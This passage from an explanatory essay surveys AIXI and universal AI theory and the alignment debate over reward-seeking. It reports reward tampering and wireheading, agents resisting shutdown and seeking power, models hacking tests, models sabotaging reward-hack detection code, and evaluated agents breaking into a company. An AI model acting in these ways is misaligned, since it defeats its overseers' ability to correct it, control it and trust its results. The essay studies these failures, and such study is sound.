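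This affects how directly each theory can be applied. Howard could apply dynamic programming to the Sears catalogues because the company had the data and about 50 states were enough. Exact AIXI can't be applied even to a two-state world, because its mixture still contains every program. To use the model, a designer has to replace the mixture with a set of hypotheses that a computer can handle. If that set is a short list with a probability for each entry, the result is a problem that Bellman knew how to write down in the 1950s.

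## What has AIXI given to practice and to alignment so far?

AIXI has mostly contributed vocabulary so far. A few research teams have built programs based on it, but it is hard to name a deployed product that relies on its theorems. In alignment, it has done more to show how an ideal reward-maximizer would go wrong than how to build a safe one.

Researchers still use AIXI's vocabulary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure, but calls its computable versions impractical because brute force needs rapidly growing computation for steady gains. Hutter also set up a prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, because he thinks compressing well requires predicting well. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which tries to solve abstract visual puzzles by compressing them with a neural network, names the prize as its original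 inspiration.

### A version of AIXI that runs

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced AIXI's mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, and its exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. A computer can run both methods, and the resulting agent is known as MC-AIXI-CTW.

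CTW predicts the next bit from the most recent bits. A single context tree specifies how far back to look, which can depend on what the recent bits were. There are 5 such trees with up to two bits of memory and 458,330 with up to five. The agent used up to 96 bits, and CTW averages over all the trees exactly. Let $s$ be a recent sequence of bits, and let $E_s$ be the probability of everything that has followed $s$ so far, estimated by simple counting. The mixture's probability for the same bits is

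$$P_s = \tfrac12 E_s + \tfrac12 P_{0s}\,P_{1s}$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the same sequence with one earlier bit added. Half the weight goes to the hypothesis that nothing before $s$ matters, and half to looking one bit further back. Larger trees therefore get less weight, much as longer programs do in the Solomonoff prior. The program stores $P_s$ for every sequence it has met. A new bit changes at most 97 of these numbers, and the program reuses the rest, as dynamic programming does.

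The agent plans by simulating possible futures with the model, typically 500 for each action during training. It tries promising actions more often but gives rarely tried ones a bonus, then takes the action with the best average result. It looks 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the task.

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on nine small problems. In one of them, Tiger, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the right door 85% of the time. Opening the gold door gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After one report, opening the favoured door is worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ on average, so the agent should listen again. After two reports that agree, it is worth about 6.7. An agent that always waits until one door is two reports ahead averages about 1.08 per step in the long run. MC-AIXI-CTW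 scored 1.12, a difference well within chance.

The table shows the resources the agent needed to play eight of the games at or near the best possible level. The last column gives its score with a simpler planner in place of the tree search.

| Task | Steps of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
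| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to sit to listen and stand up before opening a door. On these eight tasks, MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two earlier learning agents. The ninth task was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, where the agent can't see the whole maze. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

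### Why it didn't spread

Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does badly if a short context tree can't predict its world, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. In Pacman, each step takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four steps. DQN, which learned Atari games from the screen a few years later, used images of 84 by 84 pixels. At 8 bits a pixel, a 96-bit context would hold twelve pixels.

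The other limitation is in exploration. AIXI is distinctive because, in theory, it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. MC-AIXI-CTW can't look far enough ahead to work out how much that is, so its designers made it take random actions, almost all the time at first and less often later, as Q-learning agents commonly do. The method therefore had no clear advantage over neural networks on large problems, and its planning was slow even on small ones. This is probably why it didn't become mainstream, although researchers may also have just followed the success of neural networks.

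### Training networks on random programs

More recent work approximates the Solomonoff prior with neural networks. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict their output. If short programs come up more often, the best predictor of this data is a mixture over programs that gives short ones more weight. A large enough network with enough data should therefore approach Solomonoff's predictor, within the limits on program length and running time.

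The largest Transformer (the type of network used in language models) matched CTW on simpler data for which CTW is the best possible predictor. Networks trained on random programs also did slightly better than chance on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The Transformers, trained on sequences of 256 symbols, failed on sequences of 1,024.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, also found that training on randomly generated data can help before anyone knows what the task will be. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) had one network write programs and another learn to predict their output. They rewarded the first network for programs that taught the second something in line with its recent progress. Neither network trained on natural data, yet the second got steadily better at predicting text,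 images and speech as computation increased. They used some text and DNA to choose training settings, which they acknowledge as a limited leak of natural data.

Sampling programs from a fixed universal prior, as Solomonoff's theory suggests, led to much slower improvement. Access to every program wasn't enough without a good way to choose among them. Universality may not be necessary either. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that training first on patterns from cellular automata (simple grids that update by local rules) improved later training on text more than training first on web text did.

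Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that predicting well doesn't show that a model weights programs by their length, because a model can also predict well from ordinary statistical regularities. The objection is sound. These experiments support the training method more than they support any claim about what existing language models compute.

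### A prior that keeps AIXI obedient

The choice of universal computer changes a predictor's number of mistakes by at most a constant, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly.

The construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Let $\nu$ be a world that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure from it. The new mixture is

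$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This still includes every computable world, so it counts as universal. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so experience never changes their relative weights. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the best possible future is worth 1. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.0099, because it leads to nothing in $\nu$. AIXI will therefore keep following $\pi$ as long as it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum.

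Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't make AIXI better than any other policy. Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, but the theory has no general test to tell a good universal computer from a bad one.

Extra exploration can correct an agent's mistaken belief that an action is disastrous. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that an agent eventually does well if it repeatedly picks a world at random according to its current beliefs and acts as though that world were real. The guarantee requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If some action does lead to permanent ruin, an agent that explores everything will eventually take it.

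In 2026, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed an agent called Golden Handcuffs that gets around this by using a mentor. According to *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026), the agent makes pessimistic predictions, explores under the mentor's guidance and hands over control depending on the value it expects. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, under their assumptions, the agent becomes capable and avoids certain bad events. They leave computable versions to future work.

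### Do the guarantees survive approximation?

Any real system will only approximate the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a predictor can be very close to the ideal on average and still fail badly in a rare world. Suppose its average loss over whole sequences is within 0.01 bits of the best possible, and some world begins with a sequence that has a probability of one in a million. After that beginning, the predictor could guess at random for 10,000 steps, even if the right answer was certain each time. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, but because the beginning is so rare, all 10,000 together add at most 0.01 bits to the average. If the world's weight is also about one in a million, the ideal predictor would make at most about 20 mistakes in it.

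The extra squared error, averaged over all worlds by their weights, is at most 0.007. Li and Teng think this may help explain why language models do well on benchmarks but poorly on rare tasks. They used AI tools to draft the proofs, then checked and revised them.

Suwandi extends the result to agents, which choose the situations in which they have to predict. Suppose a model learned from owners who almost never repaired their machines. Its predictions about repairs could be far too optimistic with little effect on its average accuracy, but an owner who planned with it would repair all the time. Suwandi bounds this kind of error when the planned policy stays close to what the training data covered. If the loss is within 0.0001 bits of the best possible and returns range from 0 to 1, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most about 0.06, plus the chance that the policy leads to a situation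 over 100 times as likely under it as in training. The result applies in principle to any kind of network, but the loss has to be close to that of the ideal mixture, which nobody can compute for the universal prior.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box" that let them change their own inputs. An agent that maximizes reward would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, whatever was happening outside. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step without the box and 1 per step with it, but must go 10 steps without reward to reach it. The agent then gets more total reward by using the box if it will live for more than 25 steps.

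They considered three other agents. An agent that seeks particular observations could fake them, and one that tries to predict well could make its inputs predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge behaved entirely as they expected, because using the box would hide the world it was trying to learn about.

In a second version, the environment could also read and change the agent's code. The reward-maximizing agent then behaved exactly like an agent that only tries to survive, because once the box supplies full reward, damage to the agent is the main thing that can reduce future reward.

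In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes scoring an agent by the state of the world in its model instead of by its inputs, so that it would gain nothing by changing its inputs. He concedes that the model has to be accurate, but points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Designers would still have to find the things they care about inside a model that the agent has learned for itself. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper with its reward. In one, the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function.

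### Intervening in the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would discover something like the delusion box in the ordinary world. In their example, a device displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the reward being the number on the device or the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

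Even a slight suspicion can make this test worthwhile. Suppose the agent gives the camera theory a probability of 1%, and honest work earns 0.8 a step. The test step earns 1 if the camera theory is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. Over $m$ steps, an agent that tests once and then acts on the result expects

$$0.01\,m + 0.99\,(0.8m - 0.1) = 0.802m - 0.099$$

Working honestly throughout earns $0.8m$, so the test is worth running if the agent has 50 or more steps left. The camera theory turns out to be right, and from then on the agent has a reason to stop anyone from removing the card. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the predicted result. The agent would compete with people for resources such as energy and win, leaving none for growing food.

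The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming theories about its world, and that it plans rationally, which includes giving up some reward to gain information. It must not have a strong built-in bias against the camera theory, and testing that theory must require giving up little reward. Its actions must be varied enough that some of them would give it control of the reward, and it must be able to defeat people who try to stop it.

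Designers can try changing each of these assumptions. An agent that plans fewer than 50 steps ahead wouldn't run the test in the example, but it would also be less useful for long projects. Cohen and colleagues discuss this remedy and others, such as imitating people instead of maximizing reward, avoiding risk, and inferring the goal from human behaviour, but they have concerns about all of them. Limiting what the agent can do also weakens the argument, since a program that can only choose chess moves probably can't reach the camera. A more basic objection is that training with reward may not produce an agent that plans to get reward, so the argument is much stronger for an agent like AIXI than for a trained network.

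### An agent outside its world

In AIXI's formula, the agent and the world are separate, and only actions, observations and rewards pass between them, but a real agent runs on a computer inside the world. Ring and Orseau called the separation unrealistic in 2011. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two agent-foundations researchers, made it a central problem of the field under the name "embedded agency".

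The separation causes two problems. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and no computer can work out AIXI's own actions, so it never considers a world that contains AIXI. Also, none of the programs it uses to model the world describe its choices as coming from a machine that could break. AIXI could learn from minor accidents that damage leads to low reward, but it can't learn from an accident that destroys it.

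Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano addressed the first problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether a program outputs 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program queries the oracle itself. A program could query the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so a random answer is allowed.

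In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle to define a class of worlds, some of which contain ideal agents that plan over the same class. An agent can then give some weight to the true world even if that world contains other agents like itself. This condition is called having a grain of truth. They proved that agents that explore in the way described above learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. A program can approximate the oracle in the limit. But the agents interact with their world only through fixed inputs and outputs, so nothing in the world can damage them.

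Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts its own actions with a mixture of policies, much as AIXI predicts the world with a mixture of environments. It takes the action that would be best if it then acted as predicted. This is the improvement step of Howard's policy iteration. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the agent comes to do as well as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, a universal relative of Q-learning that has no model of the world. Instead, AIQI directly predicts the return from an action, rounded down to one of a fixed number of levels. Both agents are closer to practical reinforcement learning than AIXI is, but they still need an uncomputable mixture to be fully universal.

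*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further and has the agent predict its actions and observations together, as parts of one universe. The agent's own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the other player is a copy with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses at random, cooperating has an expected value of $3q + 1.5(1-q)$ and defecting has an expected value of $q + 3(1-q)$, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 3/7. AIXI would defect, because it treats the other player's simultaneous move as independent of its own. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way.

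Predicting actions and observations together also has a drawback. Suwandi reports that Cole Wyeth and Hutter showed in 2025 that an agent that gets its model of the world from this joint prediction may lose AIXI's guarantees. This matters for language models because developers train them on whole transcripts of actions and results. A model can predict such transcripts well and still be wrong about what would follow an action that rarely appears in them.

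In *Value under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2025, Wyeth and Hutter return to the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing output. Because of these programs, the probabilities AIXI assigns to what happens next can sum to less than 1. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that one can just as naturally treat it as ignorance about what happens next, and assume the worst. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. An action has a 90% chance of a reward of 0.5, and the other 10% of the probability is missing. If missing probability means death, and death counts as 0, the action is worth 0.45. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes a reward of −1 for the missing 10%, and the action is worth $0.45 - 0.1 = 0.35$. An agent offered a certain 0.4 instead should therefore accept it only if it treats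 missing probability as ignorance.

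## Has the reward-maximizing agent model misled people about trained systems?

AIXI is defined to seek reward, but a trained network need not seek it at all. People have often reasoned as though it must. They note that an optimal policy in a Markov decision process earns as much reward as possible, and that reinforcement learning moves policies towards the optimum. They conclude that a system with enough of this training will want reward and look for ways to get it.

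The machine-repair problem shows the gap in this argument. The best policy is to run the machine when it is Good and repair it when it is Worn. A simple switch could carry out that policy without representing money. If the price of a repair rises from 2 to 8, the same equations show that repairs no longer pay. An owner who recalculates will stop buying them, but the switch will keep repairing the machine. The owner and the switch behaved identically before the price rose, even though only the owner was trying to earn anything.

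Some influential writing missed this difference. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known early book on the dangers of advanced AI, said that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and called the approach unpromising for that reason. Developers have since made reinforcement learning from human feedback a standard way to get language models to follow instructions.

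### Where the reward goes

Alex Turner, who had written his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, set out the objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Sam Ringer restated part of it in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post about a mistake he had made himself. Ringer points out that the model never receives the reward during training. The model acts, a reward function scores what it did, and gradient descent changes the model's weights to make the good actions more likely.

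The policy-gradient update makes this concrete. Take the earlier example of a model that answers "yes" a quarter of the time when "yes" is right. Its only weight, $\theta$, is the log-odds of "yes", about −1.10. Suppose it says "yes" and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(\text{yes}) = -1.10 + 1 \times 1 \times 0.75 = -0.35$$

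and the model will now say "yes" about 41% of the time. The reward was one factor in a multiplication. A reward of 2 with half the step size would have produced exactly the same model. The next time the model gets the question, its input is the question alone.

Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. The comparison is imperfect, because gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many. In the discussion of Ringer's post, one reader defended the usual comparison to training a dog with biscuits. The biscuit goes to the dog's stomach, and the dog learns because signals from its nose and tongue change its brain, which is closer to what gradient descent does. But dogs also remember earlier biscuits and can learn to expect more, so this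 comparison doesn't show that a network without such memories would seek reward.

Turner argues that such updates strengthen whatever led to the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen tendencies such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does and be able to press it, but no update so far has strengthened a tendency to do things to get the button pressed. A robot that cared about clearing rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

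The convergence proofs for Q-learning don't show that trained systems maximize reward, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A robot can't meet that assumption, since trying everything would soon wreck it. If it never presses its own reward button, it gets no update in favour of pressing it.

Another defence of the inference is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce systems that aim at it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward and seeking red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care more about food, love and other things that used to go with having them.

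Turner is right that "this policy earns the most reward" doesn't imply "this system tries to earn reward". He also predicted that reward would not become the main goal of systems trained with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, though he agreed that AIXI would pursue reward. He wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when the training starts from a language model. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of the essay but thought that Turner had put it far too strongly and had overestimated how many people had made the mistake.

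### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment from about the same time shows a system learning something other than what its designers rewarded. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava pits to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a neural network to play the game from screen images. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The program generated varied levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

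The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as though it had a different goal. They distinguish it from the ordinary failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in unfamiliar surroundings.

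Varying the training levels largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of them made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes a method that produced the right behaviour after further training on levels with moved coins, without using reward information from those levels.

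The original agent wasn't maximizing reward in the new levels, since it ran past the coin, the only source of reward. Ringer says he first took the result as proof that "we are in trouble", but later found it much less surprising. When the coin is always on the right, rewarding the agent for reaching it strengthens "move towards the coin" and "move right" equally.

But the result doesn't depend on how Ringer describes training. A reader of his post imagined a dog that gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the answer to a sum, when the answer always happens to be 6. The dog wants biscuits, but it learns to choose 6 rather than to add. CoinRun therefore shows that a reward function can leave a system's goal undetermined. It is weak evidence about whether a more capable system could come to care about reward, because the game gave this small network no information that it had a score.

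### Counting reward functions

A better-known argument about ideal agents, suggested by many writers, is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power by staying switched on and gathering resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) later turned part of this into a theorem about Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They kept the environment fixed and compared which actions would be optimal under different reward functions.

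Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two places, A and B, and stay in either for as long as it likes. Suppose also that the rewards for being off, being in A and being in B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A patient agent will end up wherever the reward is highest. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is optimal in the other four. If the room had ten places, shutting down would be optimal in only one in eleven arrangements.

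The proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes Off the best place to be, exchanging the rewards of Off and A makes staying on best. Different functions remain different after the exchange, so among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many make staying on best as make shutting down best. The same reasoning works whenever one action's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, provided a few further conditions hold.

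Turner and his colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over a range of possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\bigr]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value under the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Off has a power of 1/2, and a place in the two-place room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

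The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. It doesn't describe training. The word "most" refers to rearrangements of a reward function, each counted equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues mention both limits, although they expected the main conclusions to extend further. They write that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense takes power from others, but they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

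Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting with an example called Dreamland. The example replaces the single Off state with a large set of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. With ten dreams and two places in the room, the highest reward is in Dreamland five times out of six. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions therefore favour going to sleep permanently.

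If that prediction is right, designers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. More plausibly, it is wrong because any sensible agent would treat all the dreams as much the same. In that case, counting states is a poor guide, in the original argument as well as here. Someone could answer that being switched on allows more varied outcomes than being off, however one divides them up. That claim depends on facts about the world and on which differences an agent would care about, and the theorem doesn't establish either.

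Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about how the actual agent will behave from how an agent would behave under rearranged rewards. Applying the theorem to a trained system requires assuming that training could easily have produced any of the rearrangements. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a good reason to doubt such assumptions in 2024, when they criticized a similar counting argument about deceptive AI. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of four-digit numbers. Each sum could have any of 19,999 answers, so nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples get nearly all the other sums wrong, yet the network learned to add. Training is much more likely to produce some solutions that fit its data than others, and counting the solutions ignores this.

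Turner came to share these doubts. While he was working on the theory, Ngo told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the best possible policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and has little to do with what makes a system capable. Turner defended simplified models as a first step. He later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that ignoring him had made the work much less useful. He blames the thousands of hours he spent proving theorems about optimal policies on the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximizers. He still thinks the theorems offer some interesting insight into agents that plan using an internal measure of what they want.

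Later theorems weaken the assumption of optimality. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They show that similar tendencies arise in many kinds of decision-making, including some that are nearly random, if changing a setting such as the goal can redirect the choice from one set of outcomes to another, as the swap in the earlier proof does.

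Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár take more account of training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, which in CoinRun would include reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, then show that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it first faces that choice. The result applies only to trained agents that have learned such a goal, and it requires some way to tell which of the compatible goals training would favour, which is the same gap that the addition example exposed.

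### When a system does look for reward

Turner's critics have a stronger case when the system plans. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply to his essay, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Gwern objects that Turner treats methods such as PPO as normal and AlphaZero as an awkward exception. AlphaZero's search looks for the best predicted result, and MuZero's adds up predicted rewards when it plays Atari games. If such a system's model correctly predicted that a new action would bring more reward, the search would favour that action even if no earlier update had strengthened it, just as the owner can recalculate when repairs become more expensive.

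In the comments on his post, Ringer answers that the search in MuZero selects for whatever its learned value function rates highly, and those ratings only correlate with reward. Results from CoinRun support him. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's critic had learned to value a location instead of the coin, so a planner relying on that critic would also have gone to the wrong place. Such a planner still optimizes predicted reward, though inaccurately, and better predictions would correct it. The dispute is harder to settle for language models trained by policy gradients, because a model can write out a plan before acting even though its training algorithm does no search.

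There is also a more general argument that training could favour an interest in reward. Suppose a language model practises on 1,000 programming tasks, and in 50 of them the automatic tests reject correct programs but accept one that merely prints the expected outputs. A model that works out what the tests will accept scores 1,000, while one that always writes the intended program scores 950, and training reinforces whatever led to the extra successes. Varying the tasks won't remove this advantage. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the right-hand end meant that training could correct the agent's goal, but a model that aims for reward is aiming for what training reinforces, however the tasks vary.

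*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, develops a version of this argument. It suggests that training may favour a single goal that works in every context, because such a goal gets reinforced in more situations than a habit tied to one kind of task. One such goal is seeking reward, or more broadly seeking whatever makes training keep a pattern of behaviour. Another is scheming, in which a system earns reward only as a means to a long-term goal of its own. But a schemer has to keep checking whether earning reward still serves that long-term goal. In training it always does, so the check never changes the system's behaviour and may disappear, leaving a system that simply seeks reward.

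The weak point is the assumption that training will find a policy because it would score well. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and as a reader of Ringer's post objected, it may be unable to reach a high-scoring policy if the surrounding policies score badly. A model could also learn many separate tricks, such as printing expected outputs whenever it can see the tests, without learning to pursue reward in general.

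Language models can become reward-seeking more easily in one respect. Turner argued in 2022 that a system would acquire its main goals before it had a concept of reward, as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models, because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore already be reasoning about its score early in reinforcement learning, and an update can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

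### Cheating and wanting reward

A model that prints the expected outputs to pass a test is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the task. We can't tell from this whether it values reward. It may have learned a trick that worked before, or be trying to satisfy what it takes to be the real request. Even if it writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" in its reasoning, it could be speaking loosely about doing well or imitating how AI systems talk in the text it has read.

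Turner has proposed a test for whether a trained system seeks reward. Researchers would repeatedly offer the system a choice between completing a task for no extra reward and getting the reward without completing the task. He would count it as a reward-seeker if it chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, tried to influence the reward signal itself, and had learned to do so from standard training without anyone asking for it.

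The closest experiments have tested whether models tamper with their reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task, then gave them access to the code that computed their own reward. The models changed that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This shows that learning to cheat in small ways can carry over to tampering, but one would expect systems whose main aim was high reward to tamper more often.

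A second Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), found that learning to cheat can lead to much broader misbehavior. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be cheated in those ways. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

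The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the model that this kind of cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A desire for reward doesn't explain this well, since both versions earned reward through the same tricks and sabotage earned nothing extra. The result fits better with the idea that an update strengthens whatever the model takes itself to be doing, so breaking the rules teaches it something different from doing what they permit. The researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks vulnerable to them, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has these effects.

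Cheating also affects what outsiders can measure. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that cheating had changed the measured time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not consider the resulting figures robust. This is good evidence that a capable model games tests, but little evidence about why it does so.

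In August 2026 METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. That is closer to reward-seeking than anything the CoinRun agent did, because these agents knew there was a scorer and acted on that knowledge. But their interest in the scorer may have been a means to another goal, just as people study how an exam is marked because they want to pass or to get a job that depends on passing.

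The evidence shows that trained systems game their scores, and that some reason about the scorer when they do. It doesn't yet show that any system values reward for its own sake, and none of these findings comes from a choice like the one in Turner's test. The people who expected capable systems to take an interest in how they were scored were right about some behaviour that the CoinRun result gave no reason to expect, but they were wrong to think it followed from the definition of reinforcement learning.

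Whether a model cheats because it wants a high score or out of habit could affect which remedies work. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes steering any tendency to cheat into a harmless desire to score well. Developers could then promise the model a perfect score in deployment, as long as it did nothing dangerous. A model that wanted the score and believed the promise would no longer have a reason to cheat, but one that cheated out of habit would keep cheating, much as the switch keeps repairing the machine after the price has risen.

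## Does Bellman's case support studying ideal agents first?

Bellman's case gives only limited support to studying ideal agents first. It shows that an exact theory of ideal decisions can later help people who build learning machines. But dynamic programming also had clients and exactly solvable small problems, and by the 1980s it had a working algorithm to explain. The study of ideal agents has had less of all three, and its defenders rely on other precedents.

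### A computer the size of Jupiter

*MIRI's Approach* (Soares 2015) gives a full version of the argument. At the time, Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work in agent foundations. MIRI looked for problems that researchers couldn't solve even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. Soares expected the solutions to be useful for powerful AI systems of any design.

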